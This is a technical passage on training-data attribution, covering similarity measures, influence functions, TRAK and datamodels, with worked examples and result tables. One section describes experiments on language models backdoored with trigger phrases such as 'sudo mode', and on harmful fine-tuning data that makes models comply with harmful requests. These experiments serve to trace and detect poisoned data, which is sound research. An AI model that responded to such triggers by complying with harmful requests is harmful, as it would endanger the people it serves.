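| Similarity measure | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
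|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, cosine | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last-layer embeddings, inner product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Last-layer embeddings, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All-layer embeddings, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Loss gradients, inner product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Loss gradients, cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
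| Influence function, scaled to a cosine | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |

The cosine of loss gradients did best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. The all-layer embeddings failed the randomization test because their rankings on some datasets were similar whether the network was trained or random. This fits the earlier observation that the all-layer kernel matches examples by their backgrounds, which an untrained network can also do.

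Scaling to a cosine makes a large difference for every feature vector in the table. Hanawa and colleagues explain this with a simple inequality. Suppose a training example $i$ is a good match for the test input and $j$ is a bad one, with feature vectors $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$. The inner product ranks $j$ above $i$ whenever

$$\lVert\phi_i\rVert<\lVert\phi_j\rVert\cos(\phi_{\text{test}},\phi_j).$$

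A perfect match with a feature vector of length 1 therefore scores lower than an almost unrelated example with a length of 20 and a cosine of 0.06, since $1\times1<20\times0.06=1.2$. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a few training images with very long gradients were repeatedly the top match for test images from many different classes.

These tests measure only whether a method finds training images that resemble the test image, so the influence function's low score doesn't show that it estimates influence badly. A training image with a very large gradient may affect the predictions for many unrelated test images, in which case it should rank highly for all of them, even though it doesn't resemble them.

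### How much of the score comes from the label

The near-perfect 0.996 on the same-class test is less impressive than it looks, because a loss gradient includes the example's label. For the test input, Hanawa and colleagues used the network's predicted label. In the last layer, the cosine of two loss gradients is the cosine of the embeddings times a label factor, the cosine of $p-y$ and $p'-y'$. This factor can't be negative when the labels match, but it can when they differ, so it favours training examples with the predicted label. A method that ignored the images and returned any training example with that label would score 1.000.

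Embedding similarity doesn't use labels, so the gap between 0.996 and 0.888 doesn't show that gradients represent the input better. A fairer comparison would restrict the embedding search to training examples with the predicted label.

The same-subclass test is more informative because all the subclasses in a merged class share a label. Hanawa and colleagues found that the label factor alone scored about chance there, so the rest of the gradient must contribute. But loss gradients scored only slightly higher than all-layer embeddings (0.753 versus 0.738), and both figures have margins of almost 0.2. Last-layer cosine scored 0.636, as one would expect if the final layer discards some of the differences between subclasses.

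This test also assumes that the network still distinguishes cats from frogs after it has been trained to treat them alike. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation of a cat could include frogs, and the test would count that as a mistake. Hanawa and colleagues accept that any measure would fail with such a network, and they checked in preliminary experiments that their own networks did capture the subclasses.

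Engel and colleagues object to judging a kernel by whether it retrieves the right class, because the kernel is meant to reflect the network's behaviour. The tests partly address this objection, since the same-class test uses the predicted class instead of the true one, and the randomization test checks whether the kernel depends on the network. But the rest of the objection is still serious. When the ResNet18 classified a bird on a wire as a plane, the trace NTK retrieved images of diagonal shapes, often from other classes. Those images may explain the mistake better than a typical plane would, but the same-class test would count them as failures.

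The randomization test does not establish faithfulness either. It only rules out measures that give much the same ranking whatever the network has learned. A measure that used the trained parameters to generate random scores would pass it. Hanawa and colleagues call all three tests minimal requirements. Failing one is a reason to doubt a measure, but passing all three is weak evidence that it finds the examples behind a prediction.

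These measures all use gradients of the loss, so none is strictly the tangent kernel, which uses gradients of the model's output. The results support scaling to a cosine, and Engel and colleagues cite them as one reason for scaling the trace NTK. The results don't show how well output gradients, computed without labels, would have done.

### Planted behaviour in language models

In language models, embedding similarity has done much better than gradient methods on these tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, by training small add-on matrices. (*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* is a separate paper with the same first two surnames.) They compared the similarity of final-layer activations at the last token with three gradient methods: two approximations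 of the influence function and the plain inner product of loss gradients.

The tests used three kinds of task. In the first, the training data mixed 20 harmful instructions and answers with different numbers of harmless ones, and the method had to trace a harmful answer to a harmful training example. In the second, it had to find training examples of the same class as a test example. The classes were either five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence, or ten types of arithmetic problem. The third used backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" at the end of an instruction that made the model comply with harmful requests, and the method had to find training examples with the same phrase.

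The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was a right answer, in percent.

| Task | Llama 2: gradients | Llama 2: embeddings | Mistral: gradients | Mistral: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 100 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 80 | 29.2 | 97.5 | 35.0 | 98.3 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 97.7 | 21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 88.5 | 43.8 | 92.2 |
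| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 100 | 54.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 100 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one phrase | 72.0 | 100 | 82.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, three phrases | 32.7 | 100 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, five phrases | 42.6 | 100 | 20.0 | 95.7 |

The "gradients" columns show results for the plain inner product. The influence-function approximations sometimes did better, for example 39.0% instead of 14.0% on sentence transformations with Llama 2, but they always scored far below the embeddings except on the easy tasks.

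The well-established answer in the harmful-data task is that the harmful examples, as a group, made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on harmful requests that were not in their training data. The model fine-tuned only on harmless examples complied with 0.48% of the requests, and the one fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples complied with 90.48%.

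The gradient method's most informative result is 0.1%, far below the 8% expected from random choice, so something must be pushing harmless examples to the top of the ranking. Very long gradients would do this, for the reason Hanawa and colleagues give. For an answer about insider trading, the training example with the highest gradient product was an explanation of linear regression. Li and colleagues did not test the cosine of the gradients, although scaling had raised the same-class score from 0.701 to 0.996 in the earlier work. Their results therefore count against unscaled loss gradients but leave open how a scaled tangent kernel would perform.

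The embeddings also do less well on a stricter measure, the share of the 20 harmful examples that rank in the top 20. With 250 training examples, Li and colleagues found that this share was 51.3% for Llama 2 and 16.1% for Mistral. The Mistral figure amounts to about three harmful examples, where a random ranking would find between one and two. Embedding similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but it left most of the others out of the top 20.

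Several of the tasks also suit embeddings particularly well. The arithmetic problems come from ten templates in which only details such as the numbers change, so almost any comparison of wording would sort them. In the backdoor task, the trigger phrase comes at the end of the instruction. In the examples Li and colleagues show, most trigger phrases get a response with a characteristic opening, such as "Sure daddy!" after "I am your daddy". If the activations come from the end of the instruction, they are the ones the model uses to produce that opening. The comparison doesn't include a word-overlap baseline, which would show how much of the 100% reflects the model rather than shared wording.

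### Why the gradient methods failed

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. They suggest that fine-tuning may not have converged, which makes the gradients unreliable. They also argue that the influence function's extra matrix, $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, has almost no effect in a large model. Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Their theorem states that if $H$ has low rank, the matrix is close to $I/\lambda$, which only rescales all the scores.

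The proof requires $H$ to be small compared with $\lambda$, and low rank doesn't guarantee this. In a direction where $H$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the true inverse is about 0.1, while the approximation gives 10. The training gradients tend to lie in such directions, so the matrix could still change the ranking a great deal. One of the two approximations gave nearly the same results as the plain inner product, but the other often didn't.

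Their most fundamental objection is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. They report that fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. But an influence score depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, and a triangle with sides of 0.13, 0.13 and 0.18 has an angle of almost 90 degrees between its equal sides, so the two datasets moved the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions.

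The same calculation gives their objection some support. The models trained on harmful and mixed data behaved almost identically, yet their parameters changed in directions about 83 degrees apart. Very different parameter changes can therefore have the same effect on safety. However, influence functions make predictions about small changes around one trained model, and comparing separately trained models doesn't test those predictions directly.

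Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the training examples that each method selected. Models trained on the examples chosen by embeddings did better on the emotion and sentence-transformation tasks, and all methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This test checks that the selected data is useful, but its results largely repeat the class-retrieval scores, because a method that finds the right class for a validation example supplies training data for exactly the skill being tested.

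### Many right answers in no particular order

Methods do best on these tests when their features contain whatever distinguishes the planted examples. A yellow square is visible in early activations, and a trigger phrase changes the activations at the end of an instruction. Wrong labels leave the input unchanged, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* found that embedding similarity was barely better than a random order on that test. Although all three tests have known answers, the ranking of methods on one is weak evidence of their ranking on another.

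The tests work well for checking whether a method can recover a strong, distinctive cause. This is useful for finding poisoned data, where the trigger is usually unlike anything else in the training set. If a method misses such a cause in a correctly run experiment, it is hard to trust it to find subtler ones.

But the right answer in these tests is always a whole group of training examples. In the yellow-square test, a method succeeds if its top five images include any three of the 5,000 poisoned ones. Two methods could rank those 5,000 images in opposite orders and both get a perfect score. Removing one poisoned image would probably change nothing, since the others can replace it. The test shows that the group matters but doesn't measure the effect of any single image.

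For an ordinary photograph of a dog, there is no planted group of training images to find, and individual training images probably differ only slightly in their effect on it. Neither the class label nor a backdoor elsewhere in the data can show whether a particular terrier image mattered more than a particular poodle image. Finding that out requires training runs with and without those images.

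## How TRAK turns the kernel into influence estimates

TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, estimates the counterfactual effect of each training example without a separate training run for each. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", and the after kernel is the tangent kernel at the trained parameters. TRAK treats the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, which lets it use a method known since 1981 for estimating the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.

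### A logistic regression on gradients

Binary logistic regression predicts one of two classes from a score that is linear in its parameters. A neural network usually has more than two classes, and its outputs are not linear in its parameters, so TRAK has to reduce the problem to two classes and approximate the outputs as linear.

For an example $z$ with input $x$ and label $y$, let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. TRAK explains the output

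$$f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 when $p=0.5$ and about 2.2 when $p=0.9$. The cross-entropy loss $-\log p$ equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression on an example whose right answer is "yes". This turns any number of classes into one yes-or-no question, whether the label is right. Malladi and colleagues had earlier split a problem with $c$ classes into $c^2$ two-class problems, which for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would be a million.

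The disadvantage is that TRAK also needs a label for the test input, because $f$ depends on the label. Engel and colleagues criticized loss gradients for the same requirement. The predicted class can serve as the label, in which case the scores explain the network's confidence in its own answer.

Because of the label, the gradient of $f$ is also closely related to the loss gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta f.$$

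The gradients of the loss and of $f$ point in exactly opposite directions, but only the loss gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the class scores always has a length between 1 and 1.41. TRAK can therefore compare well-fitted examples by their gradients of $f$ and separately account for how well the model fits them.

To make the output linear, TRAK uses a first-order Taylor expansion around the trained parameters $\theta^*$:

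$$f(z_i;\theta)\approx f(z_i;\theta^*)+g_i\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)=g_i\cdot\theta+b_i,\qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta f(z_i;\theta^*).$$

The offset $b_i$ contains the terms that do not depend on $\theta$. Training the linearized model means minimizing $\sum_i\log(1+e^{-(g_i\cdot\theta+b_i)})$, which is a logistic regression with the gradient $g_i$ as the input for example $i$. TRAK does not need to compute the offsets because they matter only for the probabilities, which it takes from the network.

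TRAK linearizes the network but keeps the exact loss, a choice Park and colleagues discuss. Linearizing the loss as well would be too crude, because the loss is a strongly curved function of $f$. Without any linearization, TRAK would be an ordinary influence function, which has to handle the curvature of the whole network in one correction.

Each gradient has one entry per model parameter, so TRAK shortens it by random projection to a vector $\phi_i$ with $k$ entries.

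### Removing one example without refitting

At the minimum of the logistic regression, the gradients of the examples' losses sum to zero, so $\sum_j(1-p_j)\phi_j=0$. If we remove example $i$, the gradient of the remaining loss at that point is $(1-p_i)\phi_i$, so the minimum moves. Newton's method estimates this move by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a quadratic loss, one Newton step lands exactly on the new minimum. The logistic loss is not quadratic, but removing one example out of thousands usually moves the minimum so little that one step gets close.

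The Hessian of the logistic regression is

$$H=\sum_j r_j\,\phi_j\phi_j^{\top},\qquad r_j=p_j(1-p_j).$$

Without example $i$ it is $H-r_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$. Inverting a different matrix for every example would be expensive, but the Sherman–Morrison formula gives each of these inverses from $H^{-1}$. The result is

$$f(z;\theta^*)-f(z;\theta^*_{-i})\approx\frac{\phi(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i),\qquad h_i=r_i\,\phi_i^{\top}H^{-1}\phi_i,$$

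where $\theta^*_{-i}$ are the parameters after refitting without example $i$. The number $h_i$ is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high if few other examples have gradients in a similar direction.

TRAK simplifies this formula by setting every $r_j$ to 1 and dropping the denominator. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with the projected training gradients as its rows. The score from a single model is

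$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Park and colleagues justify both simplifications by experiment. The leverages add up to $k$, so they need not be small. With the 20,000 projected dimensions that TRAK used for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the average leverage is 0.4. But if all the images have about the same leverage, dropping the denominator rescales the scores without changing their order.

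### The Gauss–Newton version of an influence function

Influence functions, which also put an inverse Hessian between two gradients, lead to much the same formula. In TRAK, $(1-p_i)\phi_i$ is the projected loss gradient with its sign flipped, so examples that raise the test output get positive scores. The main difference is the Hessian. For the original network it is

$$\sum_i\Bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\,g_ig_i^{\top}-(1-p_i)\,\nabla^2_\theta f(z_i;\theta^*)\Bigr].$$

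The term with $g_ig_i^\top$ comes from the curvature of the loss, and the term with $\nabla^2_\theta f$ comes from the curvature of the network. The generalized Gauss–Newton approximation keeps only the first term. Linearizing the network has the same effect, because a linear function's second derivatives are zero.

The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the full Hessian of a network often does. A negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of its eigenvector's contribution to the influence estimate. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists several assumptions of influence functions that neural networks usually violate, including that the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and that training has reached a minimum. The standard fixes make the matrix invertible, but the score then no longer estimates the effect of retraining without the example. TRAK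 avoids the negative eigenvalues, but its derivation still assumes that training has converged.

### What whitening does to the ranking

Without the matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ and the factor $1-p_i$, the score would be $\phi(z)\cdot\phi_i$, a kernel value up to projection error. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the second-moment matrix of the gradients times the number of examples. Multiplying by its inverse is called whitening because it is equivalent to rescaling the gradients to have the same spread in every direction before taking their inner product.

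Suppose nine training examples have the gradient $(1,0)$, one has $(0,1)$, and the test gradient is $(3,1)$. Then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| | Each of the nine common examples | The rare example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Raw product with the test gradient | 3 | 1 |
| After whitening | 3/9 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |
| $1-p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TRAK score | 0.17 | 0.10 |

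The common examples rank first by raw kernel value. Whitening puts the rare example first because the nine common ones are redundant, since if we remove one, the other eight still constrain the parameters in the same direction. The whitened products of the nine common examples add up to 3, but each contributes only a ninth of that. The factor $1-p$ then puts the common examples first again, because the model already fits the rare example well.

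The same two factors appear in the earlier kernel regression with 100 identical images. Whitening contributes a factor of about 1/100, and the residual contributes 0.0099. Their product, about 0.0001, is the effect of removing one copy.

The second reversal depends on how TRAK simplifies the formula. If we keep the weights $r_j$ in the Hessian, each common example scores 0.67 and the rare one 1.11, so the rare example stays ahead. It is the only example in its direction, so its small $r$ makes the curvature there small, and dividing by that curvature cancels the small $1-p$. The complete formula would divide by zero because the rare example's leverage is exactly 1, meaning that without it nothing would determine the parameters in that direction. TRAK's scores for isolated examples are therefore useful for ranking but shouldn't be read as estimated changes in the output.

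Scaling to a cosine, which helped in the class-retrieval tests, partly undoes whitening. Sindlinger and colleagues scale the whitened gradients to length 1 so that a few very long ones can't dominate. In the example above, this gives every training example the same score, 0.71, before multiplying by $1-p$. A common example has a shorter whitened gradient because the example has eight substitutes, and the scaling removes that difference.

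Whitening can also be written using kernel values alone. Let $\kappa(z)$ list the projected kernel values between the test input and all the training examples, and let $\mathbf K=\Phi\Phi^\top$ be the matrix of kernel values between training examples. Then

$$\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}=\kappa(z)^{\top}\mathbf K^{+},$$

where $\mathbf K^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\mathbf K$ only in the directions where it isn't zero. These are the weights that kernel regression gives to the training targets when it predicts the output for $z$. TRAK multiplies each weight by $1-p_i$ instead of by a target. The score for an example thus depends on its similarity to the rest of the training set as well as to the test input. It still has the form that Tsai and colleagues derived from their axioms, with the whitened product as the kernel and $1-p_i$ as the weight.

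### Inverting a projected matrix

A random projection gives the right raw kernel values on average. Park and colleagues extend this argument to TRAK by noting that, if the gradients stay fixed during training, the outputs depend on them only through their inner products. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, object that approximately preserving inner products doesn't guarantee an accurate inverse. The inverse is largest in the directions where the gradients vary least, so it magnifies small errors there.

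To see the problem, suppose we project the gradient of each of the ten examples above to a single number by multiplying it by a row of two numbers, each chosen by a coin flip.

| Row | Common: raw | Rare: raw | Common: whitened | Rare: whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Without projection | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

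The other two possible rows give the same numbers. The raw products average to exactly the right values, but the whitened product of the rare example is ten times too small. The projection leaves only one direction, so dividing by its spread can't increase the rare example's product relative to those of the common ones. Averaging over more projections of the same length would not correct this error.

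Hu and colleagues prove that, without regularization, a projection preserves all such scores between gradients in the span of the training gradients only if it maps different vectors in that span to different points. This requires at least as many projected dimensions as the rank of the matrix, which is usually close to the number of training examples when the network has more parameters than examples. That would mean about 50,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 million for ImageNet, whereas TRAK used 20,000 and 15,000. With fewer dimensions than the rank, no guarantee can hold for every pair of gradients, though the scores for most pairs may still be reasonably accurate.

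A ridge term, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before the inversion, makes the requirement much weaker. The necessary length then depends on the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. Eigenvalues far above $\lambda$ count as almost 1 and those far below it as almost 0. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and $\lambda=1$, the effective dimension is 1.5, although the rank is 3. But the ridge term also changes the score that the projection approximates. In particular, it reduces the contribution of rare directions, which are the ones that whitening is supposed to bring out.

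Projecting the test gradient can add a further error. Any component of the test gradient that is perpendicular to all the training gradients has no effect on the true score. After projection, that component is generally no longer perpendicular, so part of it enters the estimate. Hu and colleagues show that this error shrinks as one over the square root of the projection dimension.

TRAK has no explicit ridge term. Park and colleagues suggest that the projection itself acts as a regularizer, so projecting to more dimensions is not always better.

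### Averaging over models and removing small scores

Two networks trained on the same data from different random seeds can give quite different outputs for the same photograph, and that difference can't be attributed to any training example. TRAK therefore averages over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data. Park and colleagues used up to 100 models in their experiments.

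Training on random subsets helps measure the influence of duplicates, which otherwise mask each other's effects. If a picture has one exact copy, a random half of the data leaves out the copy about half the time, which reveals the picture's own effect. The approach is also related to the empirical influences of Feldman and Zhang, who compare the average output of models trained with an example to that of models trained without it. This difference is approximately the leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets. TRAK uses its formula to estimate that effect for each subset, so it needs far fewer models.

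Strictly speaking, a model should score only the examples in its own subset, since one can't remove an example that the model wasn't trained on. However, Park and colleagues found that scoring the whole training set with every model worked slightly better.

They also average the two parts of the score separately, mainly for numerical stability. With $M$ models, the combined score is

$$\tau_i(z)=\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_m(z)^{\top}(\Phi_m^{\top}\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\right)\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(1-p_{m,i})\right).$$

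The product of the averages differs from the average of the single-model scores. Suppose the whitened product is 2 and $1-p$ is 0.5 in one model, while in another they are 0 and 0.1. The average score is 0.5, but the product of the averages is $1\times0.3=0.3$. The difference is the covariance between the two factors, and adding more models does not remove it.

Finally, TRAK can apply soft-thresholding, which moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount $\lambda$ and sets scores within $\lambda$ of zero to zero. With $\lambda=0.05$, a score of 0.17 becomes 0.12, $-0.08$ becomes $-0.03$, and 0.02 becomes 0. Park and colleagues added this step because datamodels usually give most training examples no weight. Soft-thresholding helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two-class tasks. For ImageNet, they kept exactly 1,000 nonzero scores per test image because each class has about 1,300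 training images.

### How much error each step adds

In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) mathematically checked three of TRAK's approximations one at a time: linearization, the Newton step and projection. They used two extreme cases. In the related case, the test point is identical to the training example whose influence they estimate. In the unrelated case, the test point is drawn independently of the training set.

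The table gives the typical sizes they derive, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of parameters, $k$ the projected dimension, and $B$ the length of the true parameter vector. In large models, $B$ is much larger than 1.

| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
| Error from linearization | $B^2/n$ | $B/n$ |
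| Error from the Newton step | $B^2/n^{3/2}$ | $B/n^{3/2}$ |
| Score after projection | $(B^2/n)\,(k/d)$ | $(B/n)\sqrt{k/d}$ |

In the linearized model, the Newton step adds an error that shrinks relative to the influence as one over the square root of $n$, so with 10,000 examples it is on the order of 1%. This result assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) describes such assumptions as unrealistic and proves error bounds without them for a simpler learning problem, but says that significant questions remain about the accuracy of these methods in neural networks.

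Linearization is much less accurate, with an error of the same order as the influence. When a classifier's class scores are linear in the parameters, the part of the Hessian that linearization drops is never negative, so TRAK's matrix underestimates the curvature. Because TRAK divides by this curvature, it overestimates an example's effect on its own output. For ordinary two-class logistic regression, the dropped part is zero and linearization causes no error.

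The scaling for projection is easiest to derive if the gradients vary equally in all $d$ directions. In that case, projecting and then inverting is equivalent to keeping only the part of each gradient in a random $k$-dimensional subspace. This keeps a fraction $k/d$ of a gradient's squared length, so the related score shrinks by that factor. The inner product of two unrelated unit vectors typically falls from about $1/\sqrt d$ to $\sqrt k/d$, so the unrelated score shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt{k/d}$.

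If $k/d=1/100$, related scores fall 100-fold and the background of unrelated scores falls 10-fold. A related example that scored 50 against a background of 1 would then score 0.5 against a background of 0.1 and still stand out. One that scored 5 would drop to 0.05, below the background. Tong and colleagues conclude that $k$ must be much larger than $d/B^2$ to keep related scores above the background.

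Averaging over models makes this easier, because the errors for unrelated examples partly cancel. With $M$ independent models and projections, the background falls by a further factor of $\sqrt M$. At $k/d=1/100$, averaging the scores of 100 models would therefore make up for the whole loss of separation. This calculation assumes that complete scores are averaged, whereas TRAK averages the two parts of the score separately. Tong and colleagues argue that this can bias the size of the scores without changing which group's scores are larger.

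### Large influences stand out, but the order changes

To check the theory, Tong and colleagues simulated a three-class problem with 100 features and 200 parameters. They compared TRAK's scores with the true effects, found by refitting the model without each selected example. The table shows the 5th percentile of the related scores divided by the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores, using absolute values. A ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

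| Score | Related, 5th percentile | Unrelated, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| After the Newton step | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, $k=0.75d$ | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, $k=0.5d$ | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, $k=0.25d$ | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected, $k=0.1d$ | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

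Linearization makes the scores 60% to 80% too large, as expected from the missing curvature. But it inflates both groups by similar amounts, so it hardly affects the separation between them. The Newton step changes almost nothing. Projection causes most of the loss of separation, and by $k=0.25d$ the groups overlap.

The square-root rule also predicts the loss of separation between related and unrelated scores fairly well. Before projection, the 95th percentile of the related scores is 9.0 times that of the unrelated ones. The rule predicts that this ratio falls to 6.4 at half the dimensions, 4.5 at a quarter and 2.8 at a tenth. The measured ratios are 6.6, 5.1 and 3.9.

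In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, Tong and colleagues tested rankings directly. They reduced each image to 200 random features and trained a linear classifier with 1,800 parameters, which reached a test accuracy of only 39%. For each of 100 test images, they ranked the same 100 training images by their true effect and by each approximation.

| Score | Same top image, out of 100 tests | Average overlap of the top ten |
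|---|---|---|
| After linearization | 74 | 77% |
| After the Newton step | 75 | 77% |
| Projected, $k=0.75d$ | 68 | 58% |
| Projected, $k=0.5d$ | 44 | 47% |
| Projected, $k=0.25d$ | 26 | 34% |

Random rankings would agree on the top image about once in 100 tests and share 10% of the top ten, so even the shortest projection keeps useful information. But none of the approximations ever put the whole top ten in the right order. Most TRAK users probably don't need the exact order, but it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between the third and eighth images on its list.

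Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK loses the exact ranking but still separates examples with large influence from those with small influence if the projection is long enough. The proof of separation covers a test point that is itself in the training set, whereas the ranking experiment used new test images. They also find that if the features of the test point have a correlation of $\alpha$ with those of a training example, the example's influence is roughly $\alpha$ times that of an identical point, as long as this stays above the background. TRAK should therefore be reliable for near-duplicates of a test photograph and images closely related to it, and less reliable for the many training images only slightly related to it.

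Neither experiment used a network with hidden layers. In a deep network, removing examples and retraining also changes the gradients, which TRAK holds fixed. Linearization could cause a different kind of error there, affecting some examples far more than others.

The main theorems also require fewer parameters than training examples, but the ResNet-18 that Park and colleagues trained on ImageNet has roughly 11 million parameters for 1.3 million images. For such networks, Tong and colleagues only outline a version with a ridge term, and they expect the same scaling if the other assumptions hold. With TRAK's 15,000 projected dimensions, $k/d$ would be about 1/700, so under that scaling related scores would fall about 700-fold and the background only about 26-fold.

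That is probably too pessimistic for the most common directions. The theorems assume that the gradients vary by similar amounts in every direction, but Hu and colleagues observe that the eigenvalues fall off quickly in practice. If a few thousand directions contain most of the variation, 15,000 dimensions may preserve those directions quite well. Projection would distort the rare directions most. In the example with ten gradients, it left the common examples' whitened scores almost unchanged but cut the rare example's score by a factor of ten.

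## Tests by removing training examples and retraining

TRAK predicts the outputs of retrained networks much more accurately than plain gradient similarity does, and its predictions are much better with tangent-kernel features than with last-layer embeddings. But the whitening matrix affects accuracy even more than the choice of features does, and methods that follow the whole training run can be more accurate than a kernel computed at the end of training.

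### Datamodels

Removing a single example rarely gives a usable test for a neural network, because the effect is often smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, removed many examples at once instead. They trained networks on random subsets of the data, then fitted a linear function that predicts the output on one test example from the list of training examples in the subset. This function is the datamodel. In the notation of Park and colleagues, its weights are

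$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\bigl(\beta\cdot\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(z;\theta_{S_j})\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each training example in the subset $S_j$ and a 0 for every other. The weight $\beta_i$ estimates how much example $i$ raises the output when it is in the training set, averaged over many choices of the other examples. The last term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

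Such effects nearly added up on CIFAR-10, although this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Ilyas and colleagues took new random subsets of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their outputs. The datamodels' predictions matched these averages almost perfectly. The correlation was also strong for individual test photographs, so the match was not only due to some photographs being easier to classify than others.

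Datamodels are a useful reference for methods that need less compute because their weights come from retraining. Fitting them takes an extremely large amount of compute, and Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 networks to do it for CIFAR-10.

### How the linear datamodeling score works

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, applies the same idea to any attribution method. Park and colleagues computed it as follows:

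1. Draw 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training set.
2. Train five networks on each subset and average their outputs on the test example.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averaged outputs. This is the ordinary correlation of their ranks.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 test examples, using the same networks, and average the correlations.

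For a small example, let four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Average output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| A, C | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| B, D | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| C, D | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The scores put the first two subsets in the wrong order and the other two in the right places, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. The correlation depends only on the order, so multiplying every score by 1,000 would not change it. A method can therefore have a perfect LDS and still be badly wrong about the size of each effect.

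### TRAK's results

Park and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, on a two-class version of it called CIFAR-2, and on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BERT on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives each method's LDS, followed in parentheses by the number of trained models it used.

| Dataset | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
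|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.056 (100) | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

These figures compare the methods at particular amounts of compute, not at their best. Datamodels can overtake TRAK with enough additional models, but they need far more compute. On a single A100 GPU, computing the ImageNet scores took about two days with TRAK and would take a year with datamodels.

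Park and colleagues also tested embedding similarity, computed as the inner product of two examples' final-layer embeddings, negated if their labels differed. They concluded that it could not make meaningful predictions about retrained networks in these settings. Using the cosine instead of the inner product gave similar results.

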